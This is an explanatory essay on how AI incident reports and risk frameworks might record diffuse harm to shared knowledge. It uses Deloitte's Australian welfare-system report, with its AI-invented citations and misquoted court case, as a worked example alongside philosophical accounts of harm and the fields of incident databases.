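# Recording Harm to Shared Knowledge in AI Incident Reports and Risk Frameworks

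## What are diffuse epistemic harms, and what is an AI incident report?

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system led to harm. Journalists, researchers, companies and government bodies write these reports, and public databases collect them so that people who build or regulate AI can learn from them. A typical report has a victim, as in two examples from *From deepfake scams to biased AI* by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets common policy standards: a man in Atlanta spent ten days in jail because a facial recognition system matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana, and a woman paid €830,000 to a scammer who used deepfake videos of Brad Pitt.

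Other AI failures damage the records, evidence, institutions or trust that people depend on to know things. This is called epistemic harm. It is often diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people or events that little of it is visible in any one of them. A false footnote in a government report is a small example, and one set of false footnotes is unusually well documented.

### The Deloitte report

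Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. In December 2024 the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check the system's code against the law and the department's policy. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte described poor documentation, undetected defects, and a punitive model that made the system's errors worse for the people subject to it.

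Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He told the Associated Press that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*; the sum is in US dollars). Rudge alerted the press, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review sent questions to the department and to Deloitte.

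Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom-of-information law set out what the newspaper had asked about. Crawford had written neither of two books that Deloitte attributed to her. An article by Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist. An article by Terry Carney existed under a different title, but the newspaper's informant thought Carney was arguing against the sort of thing Deloitte cited him to support. Deloitte called that reading "misguided". A worse problem emerged five days later. Deloitte had quoted a judge, "Justice Davis", from paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier scheme of automated welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies. The case ended in consent orders, which the parties agree between themselves, and those orders have no paragraph 25 or 26. According to a press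 report held by the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI incidents, Rudge thought this much more serious than inventing books, because it meant that Deloitte had come to "misstate the common law of Australia" in advice to the government.

The number of false references in Deloitte's report is uncertain. Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations marked each source in the 141 footnotes "Accurate" or "Review required". They could not find about a dozen distinct works, some of them cited repeatedly. The main Crawford title appeared in six footnotes. But a work they could not find may still exist, and "Review required" also covered a misspelled first name and a policy document with a newer edition. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, reported three nonexistent academic references and more than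 a dozen deletions. Presumably both figures are right, and the first counts works while the second counts the places where Deloitte cited them.

Deloitte's explanation changed over the following fortnight. In a draft press statement on 22 August, it wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter on 2 September, which the Department of Finance has since released, Deloitte wrote that its team had used generative AI for two finishing jobs: shortening a summary of the *Amato* case, and completing and formatting the citations in the house style. For the citations, staff had given the AI tools the full source list and the draft citations. The tools produced errors, and the staff who reviewed the output caught only some of them. On 8 September, the employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause.

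The department also had a chance to notice the invented sources. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of problems with the footnotes. The official listed eleven footnotes with broken links but did not identify any invented sources.

Deloitte supplied a corrected version on 26 September, and the department put it online on 3 October. The firm had fixed citations, rewritten the *Amato* summary and added a note on its use of AI. According to Deloitte's list of changes, the note concerned a different use of AI, the analysis of the system's code, which the department had agreed to in advance. Readers would therefore not learn from the note how the false citations had got in. The department's publication page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), now shows that a further corrected version replaced this one on 3 February 2026.

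Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or a little over a fifth of the contract. Its chief executive apologised in a letter to the department's secretary on 14 October, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte and the department both maintain that none of this affected the conclusions. Rudge disagrees, and told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done "the core analysis". According to the released letters, an AI did analyse the code, with the department's consent, but the false citations came from a separate clean-up at the end. A fake law book is therefore poor evidence that the findings about the software are wrong. But the report was an assurance review, so the department was paying for grounds to believe its conclusions, and the footnotes were part of those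 grounds.

### Three kinds of epistemic harm

The case contains each of the three main kinds of epistemic harm, though not in equal measure.

A corrupted public record is an official or authoritative document that contains something false, which people rely on because of where it is published. For example, a report on a government website presented a made-up passage attributed to a federal judge as a statement of the law. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025), which speaks for welfare recipients, cited the report when urging the minister to stop the compliance system. ACOSS relied on the report's findings about the system's flaws, which the false citations do not disprove, but it had no way of knowing at the time that some of the report's sources were invented.

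A polluted body of evidence is a collection, such as a research literature, in which fabricated or worthless items have mixed with the good ones. One fake does little, because no single item in a literature settles a question, but every fake lowers the value of the whole and somebody has to find it. An invented book can also spread, since authors copy footnotes from respectable documents. Deloitte first tried to fix its citations in a letter of 22 August, which proposed replacing all six citations of the main Crawford title, which had pointed to several different page ranges, with one real book chapter that Crawford co-wrote. For the missing Adams article, on lessons from social security, it offered a real article by Adams about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. The sentences in the report's text would not change. A citation is supposed to be the reason for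 believing a claim, but Deloitte found these sources after the claims had been made, and a check that the works exist would not reveal this.

Eroded trust is a loss of confidence in sources that deserve to be trusted. Trusting a careless source less is reasonable. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis. Doubt then spread to Deloitte's other work. The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year, and it asked the firm how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). If most of Deloitte's reports for those agencies are sound, the suspicion they now face is part of the damage.

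(Whether damage of this sort is a harm at all, when nobody in particular is worse off, is a matter of dispute.)

### Two ways for a harm to be diffuse

A harm can be diffuse because it affects many people slightly. Suppose that 600 readers of the Deloitte report each spent ten minutes looking for the Crawford book. Together they wasted 100 hours, but none of them lost enough to complain about. The same is true of taxpayers, and of the welfare recipients whose payments depend on the system that the government was using the report to repair. Crawford, however, had a fairly ordinary individual grievance, because she found her name on books she never wrote. Diffuseness is a matter of degree, and one event can cause both diffuse and concentrated harm.

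A harm can also be diffuse because it builds up over many events, each too small to matter much. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that a Deloitte report for a Canadian government cited fictional papers attributed to researchers who said they had never worked together. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and described the problem as "a small number of citation corrections". A year later the state government of Western Australia suspended the firm over a report on a university merger that was full of AI errors, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). Each case alone is an embarrassment that a new reference list more or less fixes, but together they give careful readers more to check. If one consultancy report in a hundred contains invented sources and nobody can tell which, a careful reader has to check the sources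 in all hundred, and that extra work doesn't appear in an account of any single report.

Databases record each event separately, so this second pattern is easy to miss. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has one entry for the Australian case, *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), and another for the Canadian case, *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025). AIID also has an entry for the Australian report, *Incident 1193*.

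### Incident reports and risk frameworks

An incident report describes a particular past event: what happened, when, which AI system was involved, and who or what was harmed. A risk framework is a method for listing what might go wrong, judging how likely and how bad each possibility is, and deciding what to do about it. In the Deloitte case, the incident report is roughly the story above. Before any of it happened, a risk framework would have listed a risk such as "the model may invent citations", an estimate of how often, and a control, such as requiring a person to compare every reference with its source.

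Deloitte had that control. It told the Department of Finance that its staff had received training on "the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials". The risk was documented, and people still let the errors through. Incident reports are useful to people who write risk frameworks mainly because they show which dangers occur and which safeguards fail in practice. If nobody records a kind of harm when it happens, whoever estimates its likelihood can only guess.

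### The OECD definitions

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which one or more AI systems, through their development, use or malfunction, directly or indirectly lead to any of these harms:

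- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) serious or minor disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that safeguard fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, such as a near miss.

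Knowledge is not on the list, but the notes to the definition cover some related harms. Misinformation falls under (c), in relation to a breach of fundamental rights. Damage to elections falls under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under (d), as harm to communities, in the others. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property.

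The Deloitte case easily qualifies under this scheme, but only because of its side effects. The department's wasted money and the damage to Deloitte's reputation both count as harm to property. The harm to Crawford might fall under (c), which includes damage to an individual's reputation. The invented court passage did not obviously breach anyone's rights, so the remaining option is harm to "communities", which Perset and Aranda describe as people who share a place, a characteristic or an activity. One could stretch that to cover everyone who relies on accurate statements of Australian law. One could also call the false passage a hazard, since an official might one day act on it and wrongly cut off a payment. But then the damage to the record counts only as a risk of some other harm, and if Rudge catches the error before any official acts on it, the incident would be logged as a near miss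 with no harm.

Harms that build up fit the definition more easily. Perset and Aranda chose the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. Together, the incidents must still lead to one of the listed harms.

### Who files reports, and what for

No single authority collects AI incident reports. The OECD's monitor takes its cases from news stories in reputable outlets, while AIID accepts submissions from the public, which its editors review. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard form that nearly anyone could submit, including regulators, charities, users, the people affected, and staff of the company that made the system. The form is meant for both voluntary reporting and reporting that the law requires of companies. The reports are mainly for policymakers, who would use them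 to spot dangerous systems early, compare cases across countries and prevent repeat incidents.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm. A man jailed for a theft in a state where he doesn't live will notice. But the Department of Finance learned of Deloitte's errors from the media, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and the media learned of them from one academic who happened to know a colleague's publications.

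### Three tests

For epistemic harm to stand in the same records as death, injury and financial loss, it has to pass three tests.

A definition of epistemic harm should let two people who read the same account agree on whether it describes such a harm and on what was damaged.

Counting a diffuse epistemic harm requires a unit, which in the Deloitte case could be reports, works or footnotes. It also requires a baseline, the state of things before the damage. Consultants made mistakes in footnotes before they used chatbots, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much worse things have become.

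It is unclear how to weigh diffuse epistemic harm against other harms. Someone with a limited budget has to decide whether a thousand invented references matter more or less than one wrongful arrest. The only dollar figure in the Deloitte case is A$97,587.11, which was the size of the last instalment rather than an estimate of the harm.

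## Can shared knowledge be harmed when no identifiable person is?

Suppose a chatbot invents a journal article, and a consultant cites it in a report on a government website. Nobody may read the footnote (the unread citation). A researcher may copy the reference into a literature review and use it to support a claim (the copied citation). Or the press may find several such footnotes, and readers may stop believing another report that is entirely true (the disbelieved report).

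Somebody has made things worse in each case, but it is harder to say whom they have harmed. This matters because people who record AI incidents often look for a victim first. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), for example, requires a harmed entity.

### Harm as a setback to interests

The usual starting point is the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who in *Harm and Self-Interest* defined harming someone as invading one of their interests. A person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in their own health and in having enough money. Other interests come from long-term aims, such as writing a book or raising a family.

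Wanting something isn't enough. A football fan with no bet on the match may be desperate for a win and still have no stake in it. Distress isn't enough either. If a hit-and-run driver knocks down a stranger, a passer-by may be miserable about it, but on Feinberg's view the driver has harmed only the stranger. (A loving parent of the victim would be different, because the parent has a lasting stake of their own in the child's welfare.)

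This account easily covers the copied citation. The reviewer has a stake in getting the review right, and so does anyone whose treatment or benefits depend on it. Even a reviewer who spots the fake loses an afternoon to the search. The account also covers the disbelieved report, provided that somebody needed it. Its author wanted people to act on it, and perhaps some of them would have been better off if they had. But a reader who doubts a true report and never has any use for it loses nothing.

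The unread citation is the hard case because nobody has lost anything yet. Every possible reader may have a stake in the accuracy of the record, but Feinberg pointed out that the word "stake" comes from gambling, where it means the amount a player risks, and a player who has put money on the table hasn't yet lost it. Similarly, if a ship with rotten lifebelts reaches port safely, somebody has still exposed its passengers to danger, and philosophers disagree about whether that alone is a harm. With its category of "AI hazard", the OECD in effect assumes that it isn't.

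Feinberg's essay also suggests a way to say what is wrong with the unread citation without calling it a harm. He argued that corrupting a person's character harms that person only if they already had an interest in being good. Otherwise they become a worse person but are no worse off. Similarly, an invented footnote makes a report worse, but it may not make anyone worse off.

That seems right for one footnote, but much less satisfactory for ten thousand. For such cases Feinberg had a separate idea, accumulative harm, which the philosopher Andrew Kernohan sets out in *Rights against Polluters*. An accumulative harm is a harm to some person that many people cause together, when no one of them does enough to cause it alone. On this view the unread citation is like the exhaust of one car, which is not enough to make anyone ill but can do so when combined with the exhaust of a city's other cars.

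The standard account therefore covers more than it first appears to. But an accumulative harm is still a harm to some person, so there is nothing to record until somebody suffers, and by then it may be impossible to trace the loss to any particular false entry.

According to Feinberg, an earthquake can block someone's interests, but only human beings can invade them. A chatbot that invents a citation can presumably only block interests, as an earthquake does, so an account of the harm has to involve the people who used its output without checking it.

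### Interests that belong to a society

One response is to keep Feinberg's definition and allow that a whole society can have interests. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) takes this approach, defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishing three levels. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. When the system leads them to discriminate against one man, he suffers an individual harm. The sum of such harms to everyone in his position is a collective harm. People of any colour, including those the system never scans, also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the setback to that interest is a societal harm.

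Smuha's other examples are voter manipulation, which damages democracy, and opaque automated decisions by officials, which damage the rule of law. Shared knowledge isn't among them, but it fits the scheme well. If officials relied on Deloitte's invented court passage to cut off one person's payments, that would be an individual harm, and doing the same to thousands would be a collective harm. People who will never claim welfare would also lose something, since they too want the government to work from a true account of the law.

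Smuha also explains why people may not complain about such harms. They may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may be unable to prove it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. Even if they know, their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge, which she calls the threshold problem. The damage also tends to appear late, after many repetitions, and to result from the actions of many people, none of whom feels responsible. *Collective Societal Risks*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, similarly argues that EU rules address technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals but miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

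On this account, the disbelieved report can count as part of a societal harm if enough other true reports are also disbelieved. The copied citation can too, besides whatever harm it does to the reviewer. The unread citation probably can't on its own, because Smuha thinks societal harm typically comes from a widespread or repeated practice. The practice of publishing AI-written references that no one has checked would count.

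It is unclear what it means for a society to have an interest "over and above the sum of individual interests". Read literally, the phrase makes society a further party that can be harmed even when none of its members are. The British judge Patrick Devlin held that a shared moral code is one of the bonds that keep a community in existence, and that the criminal law may therefore protect it against private immorality. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, interpreted this as a claim about harm to society itself. If a society can be harmed because its members no longer agree, then dissent is harmful, and it would be a serious mistake for a definition of epistemic harm to imply that.

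Smuha's facial recognition example can be read more modestly, as showing that each member of the society has an interest in a condition they all share. For knowledge, that interest would be in having records and sources that work, whatever people conclude from them. On this reading, society need not be a separate victim, and the example doesn't support Devlin.

### Clean air and common pasture

Economists call a shared condition of this sort a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Clean air is the usual example, and an accurate statement of the law on a public website comes close. People can damage the air over a city even though nobody owns it. In an Irish Times interview, *How do we create the right ‘environment’ for public debate?*, the philosopher Shane Ryan compared the conditions for knowledge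 to clean air and argued that the state has a role in looking after both for similar reasons.

A commons is slightly different because it is a shared resource that its users can run down. In a shared pasture, for example, each herder gains by adding a cow, but all of them are left with thinner grass. Reading a footnote doesn't use it up, but people have limited time to check footnotes and limited willingness to take them on trust. Deloitte's staff presumably saved some hours by letting an AI tool complete their citations, which other people then spent hours checking.

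Kernohan thinks that people's rights are enough to justify a remedy when pollution has a single source. But when the pollution is public and comes from many sources, none of the leading theories of rights he examines can justify protecting people from it, so he concludes that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests. The OECD places misinformation under breaches of fundamental rights. If Kernohan is right, that category is a poor fit for misinformation that comes from many sources, because nobody may have violated anyone's rights.

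The disbelieved report seems an odd case on this view, because the good is still there but people have stopped using it. It is like a town that keeps boiling its tap water after the supply is clean. The boiling wastes time and fuel, but a chemist who tested the water would find nothing wrong with it.

### Polluted environments

Philosophers who write about "epistemic pollution" have tried to explain how shared knowledge is damaged. In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2022) notes that most people can't evaluate specialist claims themselves, so they rely on cues such as a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications, a good track record or the agreement of other experts. He describes pollution as occurring when "the cues for expertise don't correlate well with its actual possession".

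Many of Levy's examples involve imitation. Climate change deniers set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as the real intergovernmental panel's. Pharmaceutical companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. This made the companies' claims seem more reliable until the deception was exposed, which then made Elsevier, and academic journals in general, look less legitimate. Levy thinks ordinary readers who then lose some confidence in all scientific findings can hardly be blamed, since academics themselves struggle to tell which journals are sound.

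A footnote is a cue of the same kind. Few readers look it up, but its presence suggests that someone has done the reading. So an invented citation is a pollutant in Levy's sense even if nobody meant to deceive, and he allows that respectable institutions can be polluters. (The philosopher Dutilh Novaes objects that he says too little about people who pollute because they profit from it. That is a fair criticism as regards tobacco companies, but less relevant to a consultancy that failed to check its references.)

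Ryan (2018) is more concerned with culpable polluters. *Epistemic environmentalism* proposes a register of "epistemic polluters", meaning experts and certain institutions that testify dishonestly. Such a register probably wouldn't have covered the Deloitte report, since the people who signed it off apparently believed the books existed.

Cues can only mislead people who see them, so Levy's mechanism does not apply to a citation nobody has read. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) come closer in *Environmental epistemology*, where they argue that one can evaluate an epistemic environment, meaning a setting in which people find things out, without evaluating anybody in it. A house with no bathroom is a bad house even if no one lives there and the builder is blameless because lightning destroyed the bathroom. To judge the house, one only has to know what sort of creature lives in houses. Similarly,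 a reference list with invented books in it is defective from the day it appears, because of what readers in general use reference lists for. But an empty house without a bathroom doesn't harm anybody, so the argument establishes a defect without settling whether that defect is a harm.

*Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* (Blake-Turner, 2020) gives the most useful account of the disbelieved report. It starts from a theory on which a person knows something only if they can rule out all the relevant alternatives to it. Drawing attention to an alternative can make it relevant. In 2016 Colin Kaepernick became, by most accounts, the first American football quarterback to kneel during the national anthem as a political protest. Two years later a post circulated claiming that Tim Tebow had done so in 2012. A reader who doesn't believe the post may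 still have no evidence that rules it out. According to Blake-Turner, that reader no longer knows that Kaepernick was first.

Suppose a stranger at a bus station says that Barack Obama was born in Argentina. Blake-Turner argues that most people within earshot still know that Obama was born in the United States, because they have plenty of evidence against the stranger's claim. Those who have none lose that knowledge, and he thinks this is the right result. Readers who find it hard to accept that knowledge could be so fragile will probably reject the underlying theory.

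His broader claim doesn't depend on it. Repeated exposure to fabrications can lower people's confidence in testimony and train them to look for hidden alternatives everywhere. Both changes make it harder for a community to know things, even when they are a sensible response to the fabrications. Whether the doubters are being reasonable is therefore a separate question from whether they and everyone else are now in a worse position to learn the truth. Blake-Turner admits he has only anecdotal evidence that exposure to fake news lowers confidence in this way.

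Levy (2025) reports in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield argue he conflates responding rationally to evidence with a group's success in reaching the truth. Levy denies this. Whoever is right, a definition of epistemic harm needs to distinguish the two, because people who disbelieve the report may not be irrational.

### Wrongs to a particular knower

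The philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, mostly doesn't cover these cases. In one form, listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. In another, as Amico-Korby and colleagues describe it, prejudice has left a gap in a society's shared concepts that keeps part of a person's experience from being generally understood. For example, before people had the concept of sexual harassment, someone who suffered it might have struggled to describe or even understand it.

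This second form does involve a flaw in something shared, but the flaw still wrongs a particular person, and prejudice explains why it exists. The unread citation has no such victim, and ordinarily the copied one doesn't either.

Whether disbelieving a true report is an epistemic injustice depends on why people disbelieve it. If readers dismiss the report because of its author's race or accent, they do the author an injustice in Fricker's sense. If they dismiss it because they have recently seen a dozen fakes in the same format, they may not be prejudiced against anyone, and there may be no epistemic injustice. Readers miss the same true information in both cases, but a database with a field for epistemic injustice would record only the first.

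### Is the category too vague?

The broader accounts cover many ordinary events. Textbooks contain misprints, careful scientists publish results that turn out to be wrong, columnists persuade people of bad arguments, and whole populations change their minds about religion or economics. Each of these leaves some record less accurate or some source less trusted. If they are all epistemic harms, the category is useless for recording incidents, and dangerous because an official could use it to suppress an opinion. Doctors who correctly said that bacteria caused stomach ulcers were undermining confidence in respected textbooks. Levy, who generally urges deference to experts, nevertheless thinks that dissent during the Covid-19 pandemic may have benefited collective knowledge, even when the individual dissenters would have done better to defer.

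One reply is that harm must be wrongful, as it is in Smuha's definition. That would exclude honest mistakes and sincere arguments. But it would also require a finding of fault before each database entry, and the OECD deliberately included malfunctions in its definition, whether or not anyone is to blame. It would probably also exclude many invented citations, since people often pass them on in good faith.

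It seems better to put conditions on the damage. Anyone reporting an epistemic harm could be required to state a baseline, give a standard of correctness that another person can check, and identify a function people relied on that has got worse. In the same interview, Ryan answered the worry about Big Brother by pointing out that states already punish false advertising, libel and perjury. Those offences are tolerable partly because they are narrow. A court can usually establish what the facts were, and the falsehood interferes with something definite, such as a purchase or a trial.

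The baseline condition excludes most ordinary error. Scientific literature has always contained mistakes, so one more is not a change for the worse unless mistakes have become more frequent or harder to find. When the damaged document is new, as Deloitte's report was, there is no earlier, better version to compare it with. The baseline then has to be either the quality of similar past reports or what this report would have looked like if someone had checked it.

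The requirement of a checkable standard deals with disagreement. Anyone can establish that the consent orders in the *Amato* case have no paragraph 25. Whether Terry Carney's article supports the sentence for which Deloitte cited it is a question of interpretation, and no library catalogue will answer it. So the invented paragraph qualifies and the dispute over Carney does not, or not without further argument. (Who should do the checking is a separate problem.)

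The last condition is about function. Amico-Korby and colleagues argue that some environments have a purpose, which sets standards for judging them. A baseball stadium where spectators have to watch through a wall of water is a bad stadium, even if it is good art. A reference list exists so that readers can find the grounds for a claim. If an argument, good or bad, changes a population's mind, reference lists, registers and archives still do their job, so there is nothing to report.

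A social media example satisfies all of these conditions. Cardiff University's *An Epistemic Environmentalist Analysis, From Twitter to X* (2025) recounts that Twitter introduced a blue tick in 2009 to show that certain accounts belonged to the people they named. Many of these accounts belonged to journalists, some with fewer than 50 followers, so readers could use the tick to pick out reporters during breaking news. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone who paid a subscription could have a tick, including the operators of bots. The old scheme is the baseline, anyone can compare accounts with the people they claim to represent, and readers had used the tick to sort sources. The example also shows why the function matters as well as the truth of individual statements. Because the symbol looked the same, readers could go on trusting it after it no longer showed that an account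 was genuine, which is arguably worse than having no symbol.

The copied citation clearly counts as a harm. The unread citation counts if people rely on the document that contains it, as ACOSS did with Deloitte's report, because the reference list is part of what they depend on. The harm is very small, and whether thousands like it add up to a large one is a separate question. If the same citation were in a document that nobody used, it would not count. This view is close to Feinberg's, except that a stake in the record is enough, even if no loss has happened yet. Someone who counts only actual losses as harms can call the unread citation a hazard, and should still want it recorded.

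### True evidence that misleads, and lost trust

The conditions work less well when every individual item is true. Tobacco companies paid for a lot of legitimate research into other causes of cancer, such as genetics and indoor pollution, to draw attention away from smoking. Levy also describes modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which propagandists fund or promote only well-conducted studies, choosing those whose results happen to support the wrong conclusion. Policymakers in the model can become steadily more confident of a falsehood while scientists converge on the truth. A person who checked each study would find nothing wrong. One can try applying the standard to the collection by asking whether the studies policymakers saw were a fair sample of those that exist, but that requires a list of all the studies, and unpublished ones often aren't listed anywhere.

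Trust is the hardest case because the natural baseline, the level of trust before the damage, may have been too high. Readers who mistook Elsevier's promotional journals for real ones trusted them more than the journals deserved, so losing that trust was an improvement. If those readers also lost trust in Elsevier's real journals, that loss was at least partly damage. A survey that asked whether people trust academic journals would not distinguish between the two losses.

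Suppose that one in a hundred reports of some type is fabricated and readers can't tell which. They should be about 99% confident in any given report. If the share of fabrications rises to one in five, they should be about 80% confident. The true reports have then lost 19 percentage points of credibility, although they haven't changed and no reader has made a mistake. That loss is an epistemic harm if anything is, and the fabrications caused it. If readers' confidence instead falls to 50%, they have overreacted by 30 points, and the blame for that further drop might lie with alarming press coverage, politicians who benefit from doubt, or the readers.

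So the baseline for trust has to be the confidence the sources deserved, which depends on how reliable they were. Often the only way to know this is to check the sources one by one. Until somebody does that for the rest of Deloitte's reports to the Australian government, nobody can say how much of the suspicion they now face is damage and how much they already deserved.

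## What do AI incident databases have fields for?

People who record AI incidents mostly fill in a schema, a fixed set of fields that often have fixed lists of permitted answers. If a harm matches none of the answers, they can still describe it in the free-text field, but then others can find it only by reading the description and can't filter for it or count it across incidents.

Much of this work starts from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its editors write a short record of each event, and other groups then classify the same records using their own schemas. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, uses a taxonomy of harms, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a taxonomy of risks and a severity scale. The OECD has its own monitor and reporting form.

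### Who or what suffered the harm

CSET's annotators spent a year working through about 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and Hoffmann and Frase described the resulting framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Their definition of AI harm requires an entity that suffers the harm, a harm that happened or could reasonably have happened, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, only 59 of the 82 incidents that CSET annotated in the information and communication sector met this definition.

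The Deloitte report would presumably meet CSET's criteria. AI tools produced the false citations, so the link is direct, and an entity can be any "person, place, or thing". In its work on AIID, CSET requires tangible harm to affect a specific entity that someone could potentially identify. For intangible harm, the entity only has to be "characterizable", meaning that one can describe a group by something its members share. One of Hoffmann and Frase's examples is everyone whose pictures were used to train an image generator. "People who rely on the report" is no vaguer, so CSET's requirement of a harmed entity probably doesn't exclude diffuse epistemic harm.

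The distinction between tangible and intangible harm causes more trouble. Tangible harm is material, and Hoffmann and Frase infer that it is "observable, verifiable, and definitive". An outsider can see a broken arm, confirm it afterwards and be certain it happened. Intangible harm generally can't be observed directly, even if its causes and effects can. If a child cries at a violent video, a bystander can see the video and the tears, but the harm could have occurred without tears.

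CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

This is a sensible reason to separate the two kinds of harm, since a database isn't much use if its annotators can't agree. But it fits epistemic harm badly, because something can be verifiable without being material. An outsider can confirm that a book doesn't exist about as easily as they can confirm that someone has lost income. Lost trust, though, is neither material nor easy to verify. Hoffmann and Frase partly concede the point, since they chose to track misinformation in AIID in part because it is "relatively easy to assess with sufficient certainty",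 despite being intangible.

CSET could reply that the annotator has verified only that the content is false, and has not observed any harm to readers. That is right if harm requires that someone lose something. But if a flawed record that people rely on is itself a harm, the annotator only needs to check the record.

CSET's annotators record three kinds of intangible harm for AIID: detrimental content, differential treatment of people with a protected characteristic, and harm to human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase include "loss of trust or belief" in their general examples of intangible harm, but it isn't one of the three kinds the annotators record.

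The field for detrimental content reads "Was detrimental content (misinformation, hate speech) involved?", and the AI Incident Database gives deepfakes, insults, threats of violence and the promotion of eating disorders as examples. The answer is presumably yes for Deloitte, and it is also yes for a fake celebrity video that costs one person their savings. Because the question is about the content, the answer doesn't show whether the content damaged anything other people relied on.

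A single yes-or-no question covers democratic norms, human rights, civil liberties and civil rights. An annotator might answer yes for Deloitte because a made-up court passage in a government document bears on the rule of law. That answer would be hard to justify for a medical journal full of invented references.

CSET also decided not to distinguish intangible harms that happened from those that could have happened, because the line was hard to draw and AIID's source articles often lacked the necessary detail. An invented citation that nobody has read therefore gets the same coding as one that a researcher has copied into a literature review, and the coding doesn't record whether the damage has spread.

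Lost time may be easier to record. Hoffmann and Frase let users add their own categories and suggest that a vehicle maintenance depot could treat delays as a tangible harm. By the same reasoning, the hours that officials and academics spent checking Deloitte's footnotes could count as a tangible harm, but recording those hours would not show what was wrong with the document.

CSET has coded only a small part of the database. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* gives a total of more than 200 coded incidents. The Deloitte record has no CSET coding.

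AIID's own editors instead list knowledge itself as a harmed party. Their records have four core fields, for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows "social or epistemic systems" among the harmed parties and defines two labels for them. "Epistemic integrity" is for incidents that make it materially harder for a particular audience, institution or process to find out what is true, check it or draw conclusions from it. "Information integrity" is narrower and concerns the accuracy, completeness or consistency of a particular record system, channel or information environment.

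The AI Incident Database's Deloitte record names ten harmed parties, including the department, several academics, the general public of Australia and "Epistemic integrity". By the editors' definitions, "Information integrity" would fit at least as well, since an official document contained false entries. Roughly, "Information integrity" covers a defective record, and "Epistemic integrity" covers its readers' reduced ability to learn from it. The distinction is useful, though both labels apply here.

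These labels depend a good deal on when an editor wrote the record. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, wrote that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had begun to track such harms more actively because they "alter the conditions under which people interpret what they see". In 2023, a group of academics apologised for sending Australia's parliament false case studies that Google's Bard chatbot had generated. An earlier copy of the AIID record of this incident lists only people and organisations as harmed, including Deloitte and KPMG.

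A label is also either present or absent, so it doesn't indicate how large the harm was. Deloitte's embarrassment is in the same list as the damage to knowledge and has the same weight.

An event has to qualify as an incident before anyone can apply a label to it. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event with a documented consequence, or a near miss. Editors usually treat a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on as a product error or an "issue", AIID's term for a hazard or recurring concern. They do the same with an invented citation in a private draft, but the citation becomes an incident once it enters, for example, a court filing or an official document that burdens other people.

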